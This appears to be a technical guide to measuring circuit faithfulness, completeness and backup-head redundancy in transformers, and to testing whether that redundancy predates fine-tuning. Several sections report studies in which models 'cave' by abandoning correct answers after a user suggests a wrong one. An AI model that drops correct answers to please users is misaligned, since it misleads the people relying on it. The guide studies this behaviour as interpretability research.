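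Because F is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that scores 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest has a gap of zero.

Wang and colleagues' second measure compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, for every subset K of C

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing a set of components K should reduce the performance of the circuit and the full model equally. If the model has a backup that the circuit leaves out, the full model will lose less performance than the circuit. When K is empty, incompleteness equals the faithfulness gap.

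Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use ratios instead, following earlier work. F(∅) is the score with every component under study ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness is the share of the score that remains when the circuit is removed, so a value of 0 means that nothing is missing from the circuit.

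Subtracting F(∅) can change the result a lot. Suppose the intact model scores 10, ablating everything leaves 4, and the circuit alone scores 7. The circuit keeps 70% of the raw score but recovers only 3 of the 6 points lost when everything is ablated, so its faithfulness ratio is 50%.

### A circuit that names one of two heads

Suppose heads A and B can each produce the full score of 10 without the other, and ablating both reduces the score to 0. A researcher publishes a circuit that contains only A.

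| Measure | Result | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 100% | A carries out the whole behaviour |
| Share of the score lost without A | 0% | A has nothing to do with the behaviour |
| Share of answers changed without A | 0% | A doesn't matter on any example |
| Completeness ratio | 1, the worst value | The rest of the model can do all the work |
| Incompleteness at K = A | 10 out of 10 | The circuit leaves out a full replacement for A |
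| Share of the true components found | 50% | Half the mechanism is missing |

All six results are correct, but the first three would lead a reader to opposite conclusions. Only someone who already knows about B can calculate the last one.

The two ratios also give the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model. As a share of the range from F(∅) to F(M):

interaction = faithfulness + completeness − 1

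Here it is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, the value for full redundancy. If A and B each supplied half the score, it would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and if the behaviour needed both, it would be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A reader can calculate this value for any paper that reports both ratios. A positive result still needs the usual checks for counterweights and ceilings.

### Where the two completeness measures disagree

The completeness ratio tests only the removal of the whole circuit. Its numerator equals the value of Wang and colleagues' formula when K is all of C, apart from the sign. Their measure also requires the circuit and the model to match after every smaller removal, which matters when a backup depends on something inside the circuit.

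Suppose head S feeds both A and B, either of which can then produce the full score, and the published circuit contains S and A:

| Heads left running | Score |
|---|---|
| S, A and B (full model) | 10 |
| S and A (circuit alone) | 10 |
| B (full model without the circuit) | 0 |
| S and B (full model without A) | 10 |
| S (circuit without A) | 0 |

The circuit leaves out B but still gets a perfect result on both measures, with a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness ratio of 0. Removing the circuit also removes B's input, so the completeness ratio doesn't reflect what B can do. Incompleteness at K = A is 10, the largest possible value.

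The IOI circuit has a similar structure, because the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers and probably the backups too. Wang and colleagues tested a naive version of the circuit without the backups and the negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so judging by faithfulness alone would favour the naive version. The omission showed up when they measured incompleteness. After they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads, the full model kept a much higher score than the naive circuit.

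This also limits what we can conclude from good ratios. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to about 200 MLP neurons, with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others, so the result is unlikely to come from fitting particular sentences. But the near-perfect scores don't rule out a backup that takes its input from those 200 neurons.

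### Incompleteness depends on the search

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten subsets built one component at a time to maximize incompleteness. Incompleteness was small for the random subsets and the classes, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But it reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact score, for the subsets built to maximize it. (The match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence.) On those subsets, the full circuit did about as badly as the naive one.

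Adding the documented backups therefore fixed the failures that simple removals reveal, but not the worst failures. Those came from subsets that mixed heads from several classes, which the researchers couldn't interpret. A low incompleteness score means little unless researchers report which subsets they tested and how they chose them. For example, Gong and colleagues reported an improvement on a single subset, the three name movers, after adding heads found by conditional co-ablation.

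The opposite mistake is to include heads that do nothing. Wang and colleagues check for this with a minimality score, which measures what head v contributes to the circuit after some other set K is gone:

minimality = |F(C∖(K and v)) − F(C∖K)|

Each head needs only one K for which this is large. In the example with A and B, a circuit that includes both passes, because removing A lowers the score by 10 once B is gone. Every head in the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of its intact value for some K, so some contributions are small.

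### Faithfulness and completeness as a circuit grows

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tracked both measures while adding components to a circuit one by one. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons to fire in each MLP layer at a time. Their circuits consisted of these neurons and did not include attention heads. They used the probability of a specific next word as the score, ablated components by setting them to zero, and did not subtract a baseline when computing their ratios.

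Given the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", the model predicts "mirror" with 99.9% probability. Three neurons alone reproduced 96% of that probability, but removing them left 90.5% of it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to redundant pathways. For comparison, removing 11 random neurons on another prompt left 99.8%.

Some of this could be a ceiling effect, though. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no ceiling. On that scale, two routes whose effects add would produce the "mirror" figures if the model still gave the word a probability of around 10% to 25% with all its MLP neurons zeroed. That would be high for a single word, so redundancy is the likelier explanation, but measuring this baseline would be a useful check.

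Korznikov and colleagues conclude that faithfulness saturates faster than completeness, but their results for individual prompts are more mixed. They compared the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.95 to the smallest with a completeness of at most 0.2. Faithfulness needed the smaller circuit on six of the 16 prompts, completeness did on nine, and they tied on one. Removing three neurons was enough to cut the probability of the word "cry" by at least 80%, but reproducing 95% of it took 15 neurons. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so the exact split matters less than the fact that either measure can reach a good score with a much smaller circuit than the other needs.

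Faithfulness can also exceed 100%. The 20-neuron circuit for "chase" gave the word 111% of its probability in the intact model, because the neurons outside the circuit lowered that probability on balance. Capping such values at 100% hides this effect.

### How much of a capability a few heads carry

The share of a score that disappears with the same kind of head varies enormously between models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this for induction. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict the first block, but it can copy the second. The score is the induction gain:

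induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second

The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token. In GPT-2 small, it was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. Mean-ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern changed the losses to 12.51 and 7.65, which reduced the gain by 60.8%, to 4.86.

Wang also ablated larger communities of heads, grouped by how closely the directions one head writes match those another reads. The table gives the percentage of the induction gain that each ablation removed. For random sets of the same size as the whole community, it gives the median of five draws.

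| Model | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
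| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The five heads account for 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain, although Wang chose them the same way in every model. Figures above 100% mean that the loss ended up higher on the second block than on the first.

The random sets are the baseline for the other columns. In GPT-Neo, random heads from the same layers destroyed almost as much as the community, so Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched random sets had to reuse 222 of the community's heads. Heads from outside the community are a fairer comparison, and they destroyed only 2.9%.

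In GPT-2 small, other heads in the community can apparently stand in for head 4.11, a previous-token head that feeds the induction heads. Removing 4.11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 members, not counting the five induction heads, destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, so the interaction between 4.11 and the 24 is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 percentage points.

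But the interaction between those 25 heads and the five induction heads is 94.7 − 72.9 − 60.8 = −39.0 points. One would expect a negative value if the 25 supply the input that the five need. The value also had to be negative here, because the effects of two lesions that each destroy well over half the gain can't add up when the total stops near 100%. Wang reads the lack of additivity as a sign of redundancy, which fits the first calculation better than this one. The same 30 heads can yield a positive or negative interaction, depending on how a researcher divides them.

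### How many examples a lesion affects

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They kept only the images for which a model correctly gave both the usual colour ("red") and, when asked about the picture, the colour shown ("blue"). They then zeroed the heads that seemed to favour the answer from memory and counted how often the model's answer about the usual colour changed to the colour in the picture.

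| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable images, out of 467 | 212 | 121 |
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by ablating the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Most answers flipped by ablating one head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL, testing one head at a time would miss most of the examples that the group affects. In PaliGemma, a single head accounts for about 60% of the group's effect.

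The 85.5% is a share of the flipped answers, or about 124 images. Those images make up 58% of the usable ones and 27% of the full set, so an example-level figure can't be interpreted without its denominator.

The 85.5% also doesn't show that Qwen-VL has backups. An answer flips only when the other colour overtakes it, so the same figure could come from many small, additive contributions to the right answer's lead. Lietzow and colleagues found that single lesions reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7, so at least some of these heads were active in the intact model. Calculating the interaction from the lead would show whether the heads also compensate for one another. Qwen-VL's group is also more than twice as large as PaliGemma's, which by itself makes each head's share more likely to be too small to flip an answer.

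The heads seem specific to answering from memory. When the question was about the colour in the picture, the same lesions changed only 2.4% of Qwen-VL's answers and 0.8% of PaliGemma's. The copying heads in Huang's study of GPT-2 small also had a large effect, but the evidence that it was specific was weak.

The share of examples that ablation affects also depends on the prompts, even when the heads are nearly the same. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on images with other oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. It again selected 19 of Qwen-VL's original 21 heads and seven of PaliGemma's eight, but ablating the new groups flipped only 48.5% of Qwen-VL's answers and 58.8% of PaliGemma's. Those figures are rough because only 33 images were usable for Qwen-VL and 17 for PaliGemma.

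### What counts as a true component

Measuring what share of the true components a method finds requires a list of those components. Even for IOI, the list of backups depends on a cutoff that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. A method can also find a high share just by selecting many components. Wang's community in Pythia-2.8B contains four of the model's five strongest induction heads, but it includes 43% of all the heads, so a random set of that size would contain about two of the five.

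There may not be a single correct list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five Pythia models. The search was run three times on each model for each of five sets of prompts, four grouped by how common their tokens were and one mixed control. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one frequency band also helped on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

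The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many circuits that do the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules, confirmed by ablation that each rule used different components, and found that their method told the two apart.

Suppose one search returns only component A and another returns only B, which is interchangeable with A. Someone who treats the first circuit as the correct one would conclude that the second search found 0% of the true components.

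Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is a sensible way to find stable structure but a poor way to find backups, because interchangeable parts are the ones most likely to vary between runs. The 99% also measures only how well the shared connections work alone, so the full model could still use the others.

Their study also shows that a circuit's score depends on which connections the evaluation keeps active. A circuit can be a list of connections, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component on the list. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections. Under the looser test, an unlisted backup route can keep working, and its output then counts toward the circuit's score.

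### What a coverage figure has to state

A reader can use a coverage figure only if it comes with five pieces of information.

- The score. Take an IOI prompt on which GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% and has a logit difference of 3.56. A lesion that lowers both names' logits by 1 leaves the logit difference unchanged, but cuts the right name's probability to about 26% and raises the loss from 0.71 to 1.33. The lesion does no damage by one score and a lot by the other.
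- The replacement value, since the same heads can seem to carry very different shares of a behaviour under zeros and under a gentler constant.
- The prompts, including how many the researchers excluded and why. Lietzow and colleagues' percentages cover only the images on which the model answered both questions correctly.
- The subsets tested. Readers need to know whether the researchers removed the heads singly, all together or in smaller groups, and whether they searched for the worst case.
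- The random baseline, matched by size and layer, with its spread as well as its average.

Wang found that simultaneously replacing the outputs of five induction heads in GPT-2 small with their means removed 60.8% of the induction gain on 32 prompts of repeated random tokens. Doing the same to each of five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed at most 1.4%.

Determining whether pre-training or fine-tuning produced the pathway requires running the same lesions on the base model. Even a high coverage figure reported with all this information doesn't show which one did.

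## Testing whether the redundancy was there before fine-tuning

A researcher can test whether a fine-tuned model inherited its backup heads by ablating the same heads in it and in its base model. The researcher scores each model under four conditions: intact, without the primary heads, without the candidate backups, and without both groups. These scores give the interaction between the two groups, which is positive when removing the backups lowers the score more if the primary heads are already gone. Dividing the interaction by each model's intact score makes the two models comparable.

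Chhabra and colleagues ran a similar test by removing groups of heads from GPT-2 small before and after fine-tuning, but they compared the damage from removing each group, not the interactions. The full procedure below is therefore a proposal that combines existing methods.

### Running the same lesions on both models

1. Choose prompts on which both models show the behaviour, and a score with room to fall in both.
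2. List the primary heads and the candidate backups, and use the same list for both models.
3. Run the four conditions in each model with the same replacement rule. For mean ablation, this means taking each model's averages from its own activations. Fine-tuning can shift a head's average output, so the base model's average could add false information to the fine-tuned model.
4. Repeat the lesions with random sets of heads, matched by size and layer.
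5. Calculate each damage and the interaction, and divide them by that model's intact score.
6. Resample the prompts many times, using the same sample for both models each time, to see how uncertain the difference between their shares is.

The last step matters because an interaction can be statistically significant in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, even when its size barely differs between them.

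The following numbers are invented. They are logit differences for a behaviour that fine-tuning has greatly strengthened.

| Heads removed | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Primary heads | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| Backups | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.2 |

| Measure | Base | Share of 3.0 | Fine-tuned | Share of 12.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the primary heads | 0.3 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
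| Damage from removing the backups | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Damage from removing both | 2.1 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.90 |
| Interaction | 1.7 | 0.57 | 5.8 | 0.48 |

The base model already had the redundancy. The raw interaction more than triples after fine-tuning, but the intact score quadruples, so the interaction's share of the score falls from 0.57 to 0.48. The raw increase alone could easily be mistaken for redundancy that fine-tuning created. The backups' role in the intact model did change, with their own share of the score rising from 0.03 to 0.25, so this is a case of inherited redundancy with promotion.

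The interaction share is smaller after fine-tuning because the backups contribute more in the intact model, not because they have become less capable. With the primary heads gone, removing the backups lowers the base model's score by another 1.8, or 0.60 of its intact score, and the fine-tuned model's by another 8.8, or 0.73. The interaction is this drop minus the drop from removing the backups in the intact model. A report should therefore give both drops as well as the interaction.

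Dividing by the intact score makes sense only if a score of zero means the model has no information about the answer, as it does for the logit difference. Guessing on a question with seven options gives an accuracy of about 0.14, so the researcher should subtract that from every accuracy score before dividing.

### Searching again in each model

Testing the same list of heads in the pre-trained and fine-tuned models can miss a backup whose job has moved to another head. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) contains an example from pre-training. It tested how well a 14-million-parameter model used context to work out which sense of an ambiguous word was meant. Removing head 1 of layer 3 hurt performance early in training, while removing head 2 of the same layer hurt it later. Someone who tested only head 1 at both points would conclude that the mechanism had faded.

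Each model therefore needs its own search for primary heads, then a search for backups with those heads removed. The cutoffs should also be shares of the model's intact score. With a fixed cutoff, such as adding at least 0.1 to the logit difference, more heads will qualify in a model that scores 12 than in one that scores 3, even if each head contributes the same share of the score in both. Fine-tuning could then seem to bring new heads into the circuit. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, for instance, the fine-tuned circuits had 175 heads and the base circuit had 72, so it matters whether the cutoff was equally strict for both.

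The researcher then tests each list in the other model. The most informative test is to remove the base model's primary heads, then also remove the heads that act as backups in the fine-tuned model. If the second removal does further damage, those heads were already backups in the base model. If it doesn't, they may be new backups, though the base model could still have had different ones.

### Matching the results to a history

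| History | Backups' own share | Interaction share | Result of the new searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Small in both | Positive and similar in both | The same backups in both models |
| Inherited and strengthened | Small in both | Positive in both, and similar or larger after fine-tuning | The same backups, with more effect |
| Promoted | Small in the base model, larger after fine-tuning | Positive in the base model, often smaller after fine-tuning | A former backup is now among the primary heads |
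| New | Small in the base model, any size after fine-tuning | About zero in the base model, positive after fine-tuning | No backups in the base model |
| Lost | Small in both | Positive in the base model, about zero after fine-tuning | No backups in the fine-tuned model, where removing the primary heads now does much more damage |

No row covers the case where both models have a positive interaction but different backups. Here the behaviour was already redundant before fine-tuning, but the route that now provides the redundancy is new, and the researcher should report both facts. Heads in the same group can also have different histories, in which case the researcher should repeat the lesions on smaller groups.

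The "new" row needs the most evidence because it depends on finding no redundancy in the base model. The search could have missed a third group of backups, or compensation spread over many heads. A positive interaction in either model could also come from counterweights, and fine-tuning could turn a counterweight into a backup without changing the interaction much. The checks for a real backup therefore apply to both models.

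### When the base model doesn't show the behaviour

If the intact base model scores about zero, you can't learn much by lesioning it. Removing heads can barely lower the score, and shares calculated by dividing by the intact score are meaningless when that score is near zero. The low score could mean that the base model has no mechanism for the behaviour, or that it has one the prompts don't activate.

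In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) showed how much the prompt can affect whether base models "cave", meaning that they give up a correct multiple-choice answer after a cue such as a user suggesting a wrong one. (A different team measured self-repair in models of different sizes.) Four of their six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to give up. In plain text, base models caved often.

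Putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question also raised caving in the Llama-3.1-8B base model from 0.22 to 0.69, without any training. The 0.69 comes from questions on which a fine-tuned model caves, so it isn't a rate for questions in general. But the increase shows that a base model can have a mechanism that the usual prompt doesn't activate. A researcher should try plain text and worked examples before deciding that the base model lacks a behaviour. If either produces the behaviour, the researcher can run the lesions, adding the same text to the fine-tuned model's prompts.

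If nothing else works, the researcher can still check whether the candidate heads attend to the right tokens and copy them. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compares a head before and after fine-tuning by running the same text through both models, listing all of the head's attention weights in each, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. A value near 1 means that the head's attention pattern barely changed.

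This doesn't show what the head writes, so we should also run a copying test like the one Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers. That test works even if the model never performs the full task. A head that passes both tests in the base model already had the components the task requires, but it might never have received the signal that activates them.

Gupta and colleagues warn that a head may attend to an option's letter because the model is already about to choose that option. They therefore treat the attention pattern as descriptive and base their causal claims on interventions.

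### Copying activations between models

Cross-model activation patching, which *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* introduced, is one such intervention. It copies an activation between two models on the same prompt, instead of between two prompts in one model:

1. Run both models on the prompt and record their scores. The prompt has to divide into the same tokens in both.
2. Choose a head, and save its output from the source model at every token position of interest.
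3. Run the receiving model, replace that head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the models the copy closed.
5. Swap the source and the receiver and repeat.
6. Do the same with random heads from the same layers.

For step 4, a formula that *Test, then Route* (2026) uses for patching between prompts works equally well between models:

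R = (patched score − receiver's score) / (source's score − receiver's score)

If the base model scores 1, the fine-tuned model scores 9 and the patched base model scores 5, R is 0.5. A value of 0 means the copy didn't change the score, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. R becomes unreliable when the base and fine-tuned models score almost the same.

The choice of score can change which heads appear important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using probability as the score can miss components that hurt performance. This matters here because fine-tuning can strengthen heads that hurt performance along with those that help.

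A researcher can copy a head's attention pattern from one model into the other, so that the receiving head uses the copied pattern with its own value and output weights. If giving the base model the fine-tuned pattern closes the gap between the models, the base head could already copy the right information and fine-tuning changed where it attended. Copying the head's output instead can't show what the receiving head could do, because the copied output replaces everything that head computes.

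Chhabra and colleagues found that the two tests can give opposite results. They trained GPT-2 small to answer with the repeated name instead of the correct one, then copied activations for head 8.11 from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the head's attention pattern lowered the score for the correct name, while copying its output raised it. They attribute the increase to the weights that determine what the head writes. But the copied output also depends on the fine-tuned pattern and the earlier layers of the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't isolate those weights. Copying only the head's values, while keeping the original model's attention pattern, would test them more directly.

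Copying an output can also give the base model the answer. Suppose the base model can't work out that the next word is "Mary", but a late head in the fine-tuned model writes a vector that means "Mary". Copying that vector into the base model will make it predict "Mary" whether or not it has any relevant mechanism of its own. A high R for a late head therefore shows that the base model can use the vector, but not that it could have produced it.

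Copying all of a layer's hidden states from one model into another makes the origin of a difference even harder to find. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) did this between a base model and a preference-tuned one (a model trained on people's choices between answers). The copied states carry everything their original model computed up to that layer, so the test can show the depth at which a difference is present but not which heads produced it.

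### Copying in both directions

Copying states from one model into another can also put the receiving model in a state that neither model would reach by itself. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with versions fine-tuned on example answers, reports such a case in Apertus. Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the tokens after a passage of text lowered its score to −0.48, well below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04. An R far above 1 suggests this problem, while agreement between the two directions of copying makes it less likely.

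Gupta and colleagues tested two pairs of checkpoints, one from Tulu-3-8B and one from OLMo-2-7B. Each pair consisted of a model before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which made the model more susceptible to cues. The researchers gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers and left the rest of its computation unchanged. When the cue was a suggested answer, this closed 61% to 73% of the gap in susceptibility, whichever checkpoint received the patterns.

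Their controls also show why random layers should be drawn from outside the layers known to be involved. In Tulu, some random sets closed 63% to 74% of the gap, as much as the chosen layers. All of these sets included layer 17, which holds one of the main heads in the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they specified in advance a second set of controls that avoided all the layers they knew to be involved. None of the 20 new sets in either model moved the gap by 30% or more.

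None of these experiments tests for backups, and the usual procedure would miss a dormant one, just as copying between prompts does. To test for backups, a researcher could remove the primary heads from the fine-tuned model, then save the backups' outputs and copy them into the base model with its primary heads also removed. This would show whether the base model could use the compensating signal. To find out whether the base model's own backups could produce that signal, the researcher would have to work with the weights.

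### Resetting heads to their base weights

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) distinguishes two tests in its study of checkpoints from a single training run. Copying a head's output from one checkpoint to another tests whether that output is enough to change the second checkpoint's behaviour. Copying the head's weights instead, so that it computes a new output from the inputs it receives there, tests whether what the head has learned is enough.

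To test a backup's origin, a researcher can take the fine-tuned model, reset the candidate backups to their base weights, and remove the primary heads. In the invented example, the fine-tuned model scored 10.0 without its primary heads and 1.2 when the backups were removed too. If it scores 9.5 with the backups reset and the primary heads removed, the backups' base weights are enough for nearly all of the compensation. If it scores 2.0, the compensation depends on changes that fine-tuning made to those heads. The researcher should also score the reset model with its primary heads running, since the backups contribute to the intact model too.

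Neither result alone shows whether pre-training or fine-tuning made the redundancy. A reset head still receives its input from fine-tuned layers, so it might succeed only because fine-tuning improved that input. It might also fail because fine-tuning changed the input's form and the old weights no longer fit it. The opposite transplant helps with the first problem. If the base model's own backups compensate when its primary heads are removed, they can work without the improved input. Resetting random heads helps with the second problem by showing how much harm the mismatch does in general.

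Gupta and colleagues ran the closest published version of a reset. They copied the base model's query and output weights, which help determine what a head attends to and what it outputs, into the heads that cause caving in fine-tuned models. Caving barely changed. In Tulu, resetting the key and value weights also made little difference. To check that copying weights can affect caving at all, they copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into its base model, and caving rose. The experiment shows that the difference in caving between base and fine-tuned models didn't depend on the reset weights, but it doesn't test for backups because they didn't remove any primary heads.

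Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, worked in the other direction, putting one component's fine-tuned weights at a time into the base model. For attention heads, they copied only the query and output weights, because in some models several heads share key and value weights, and copying those for one head would also change the others. They measured the effect with the same kind of ratio as R. The score was how closely the model's internal state matched a direction associated with following an instruction, such as writing in capital letters.

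On the capital-letters task, copying activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly identified MLP neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but giving the base model their fine-tuned weights restored little of it. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads gather and pass on a signal that the early neurons produce. So a head can be essential to a behaviour that fine-tuning strengthened even if the important changes were elsewhere. If resetting the backups has no effect, the next step is to reset the MLPs that feed them.

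Testing every head in Llama-3.2-3B took about 385 seconds, while a gradient estimate took 4 seconds. The two methods agreed on about two-thirds of the top 20 heads, so the estimate is useful for choosing candidates but can't replace the full test.

### Resetting one head can miss redundancy too

Resetting a single head to its pre-trained weights has the same weakness as removing one. Suppose fine-tuning taught heads A and B to do the same job, and either is enough. Resetting one leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but resetting both would reveal what fine-tuning did. Copying A's fine-tuned weights into the base model could also reveal it, provided A doesn't depend on other changes from fine-tuning.

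Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors starred together. Because the films were invented, any ability to recall these facts had to come from fine-tuning. They then ran each model with fine-tuned weights at some token positions and base weights at the rest.

The positions that mattered most were the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Using fine-tuned weights at both nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere except these two left accuracy close to zero. For some models and sentences, one position was enough. This suggests that fine-tuning can create two routes to the same fact, one where the model attaches the information to the name as it reads the name, and another where it retrieves the information just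 before the answer.

Whether one route could replace the other depended on the model. In three of the four, accuracy was near zero whenever the last token used base weights, so the other route was not enough on its own. GPT-2 XL was much more accurate in this condition, which is closer to real redundancy. Nief and colleagues tested positions rather than sets of heads, but their design is easy to adapt to heads. A researcher could reset the primary heads alone, the backups alone, and both together to base weights, then calculate the interaction between the resets. A positive value would mean that fine-tuning had made changes in each group that could substitute for changes in the other.

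### Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning

Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can miss changes to its pathways in between. For instance, a backup might disappear early in fine-tuning and a different one form later. Repeating the lesions on checkpoints saved during fine-tuning makes such changes visible.

Xu ran the same lesions on one model at steps 800 and 4,000 of its training. At step 4,000, the intact model's accuracy was 0.843. Removing four heads one at a time lowered it by 0.012, 0.036, 0.071 and 0.247, a total of 0.366, while removing them together lowered it by 0.692. The difference of 0.326 is 39% of the intact model's accuracy. Removing four control heads left accuracy at 0.847. Calculating this difference at every checkpoint would show when it arose, although a score with no ceiling would be better than accuracy.

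*Thinking Sparks!* used checkpoints saved during fine-tuning to rebuild the circuit for mathematics problems every 100 steps, and recorded which heads were in it but not in the base model's circuit. During training on worked solutions, about half of these "emergent" heads had appeared by the first checkpoint, and most stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

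Those dates don't show when a backup arose. A dormant backup in the base model would also be absent from the base circuit, so it would count as emergent if fine-tuning promoted it. But the early burst of changes suggests that evenly spaced checkpoints can start too late. A better plan would be to save the model at steps such as 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and calculate the interaction share at each.

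A backup inherited from pre-training would have a positive share at step 0, while a new one would start near zero and rise. If fine-tuning promoted the backups, removing them alone would do more damage as fine-tuning went on. The researcher should repeat the search for heads at a few checkpoints, in case different heads take over the job.

### Fine-tuning with the candidate heads frozen

Another proposal is to fine-tune the base model again with the candidate backup heads' weights frozen. If the same heads still compensate in the new model, fine-tuning didn't need to change their weights, but if they don't, the original fine-tuning probably relied on changing them. A second run with random heads frozen would show how much freezing itself affects fine-tuning, and a new search for backups would show whether other heads had become backups instead.

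A head's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, reset 108 of the 384 heads in BLOOM-1b7 to random weights and trained them with all other weights frozen. About 200 of the frozen heads were in a part of the model that the procedure hadn't touched. By the third pass through the data, 76 of these had changed their average attention to the first token by more than 5 percentage points, because the retrained heads had changed the input they received.

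A head whose weights were frozen during fine-tuning could still become a backup if other parts of the model learned to send it the right signal. The redundancy would then be new even though the head's weights were old, so the frozen-head design doesn't remove the need to lesion the base model.

Schallon froze weights by setting their gradients to zero, which works only if the training procedure doesn't also shrink weights in a separate step. Many procedures do shrink them, through a setting called weight decay, which Schallon turned off. Comparing the frozen weights before and after training takes seconds and should show no difference.

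### Control fine-tunes

A change that appears after fine-tuning may not come from the examples that seem relevant. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples with no cues. In chat format, the model's caving rose at least to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of code had about the same effect. Someone who compared only the base model with the fully trained one might have attributed the increase to examples in which the assistant agreed with the user.

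A control fine-tune on unrelated data, with the same number of steps and learning rate, would show whether a change in redundancy depends on the content of the training data. If both fine-tunes raise the interaction share equally, fine-tuning still caused the added redundancy, but removing particular examples won't prevent it.

The best control often differs in only one respect. To separate what the model learned about the task from what it learned about particular films, Nief and colleagues also trained a model on examples in the same form as the test but without the facts it asked about. The attention weights that mattered for retrieval at the last token came mainly from learning the task, while the late MLPs had to learn the specific facts. An equivalent control for a backup would be a model trained on the same sentence patterns without the behaviour.

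Results can also vary between training runs with the same data, and one way to deal with this is to test several networks of each kind. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) reports removing heads one at a time from several networks fine-tuned on a decision-making task and from others trained on it from scratch. If a backup appears in every fine-tuned network and in none trained from scratch, pre-training probably contributed to it. If it appears in both kinds, the task data alone can produce it, though pre-training may still have produced it first in the fine-tuned networks.

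### Common errors and how to recognise them

| Error | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing raw scores | Nearly every damage grows by about the same factor as the intact score | Divide by each model's intact score |
| A prompt format that suits one model | The base model fails, or puts most of its probability on tokens that aren't answers | Use a format that both can follow, or test several |
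| A ceiling in one model | Single lesions do almost nothing in that model, and its interaction shrinks when the score is a logit difference | Use a score with room to fall, and harder prompts |
| One training run | The backups change when someone repeats the fine-tuning with another random seed | Fine-tune several times and report the spread |
| No control fine-tune | An unrelated dataset produces the same change | Add a control with equal training |
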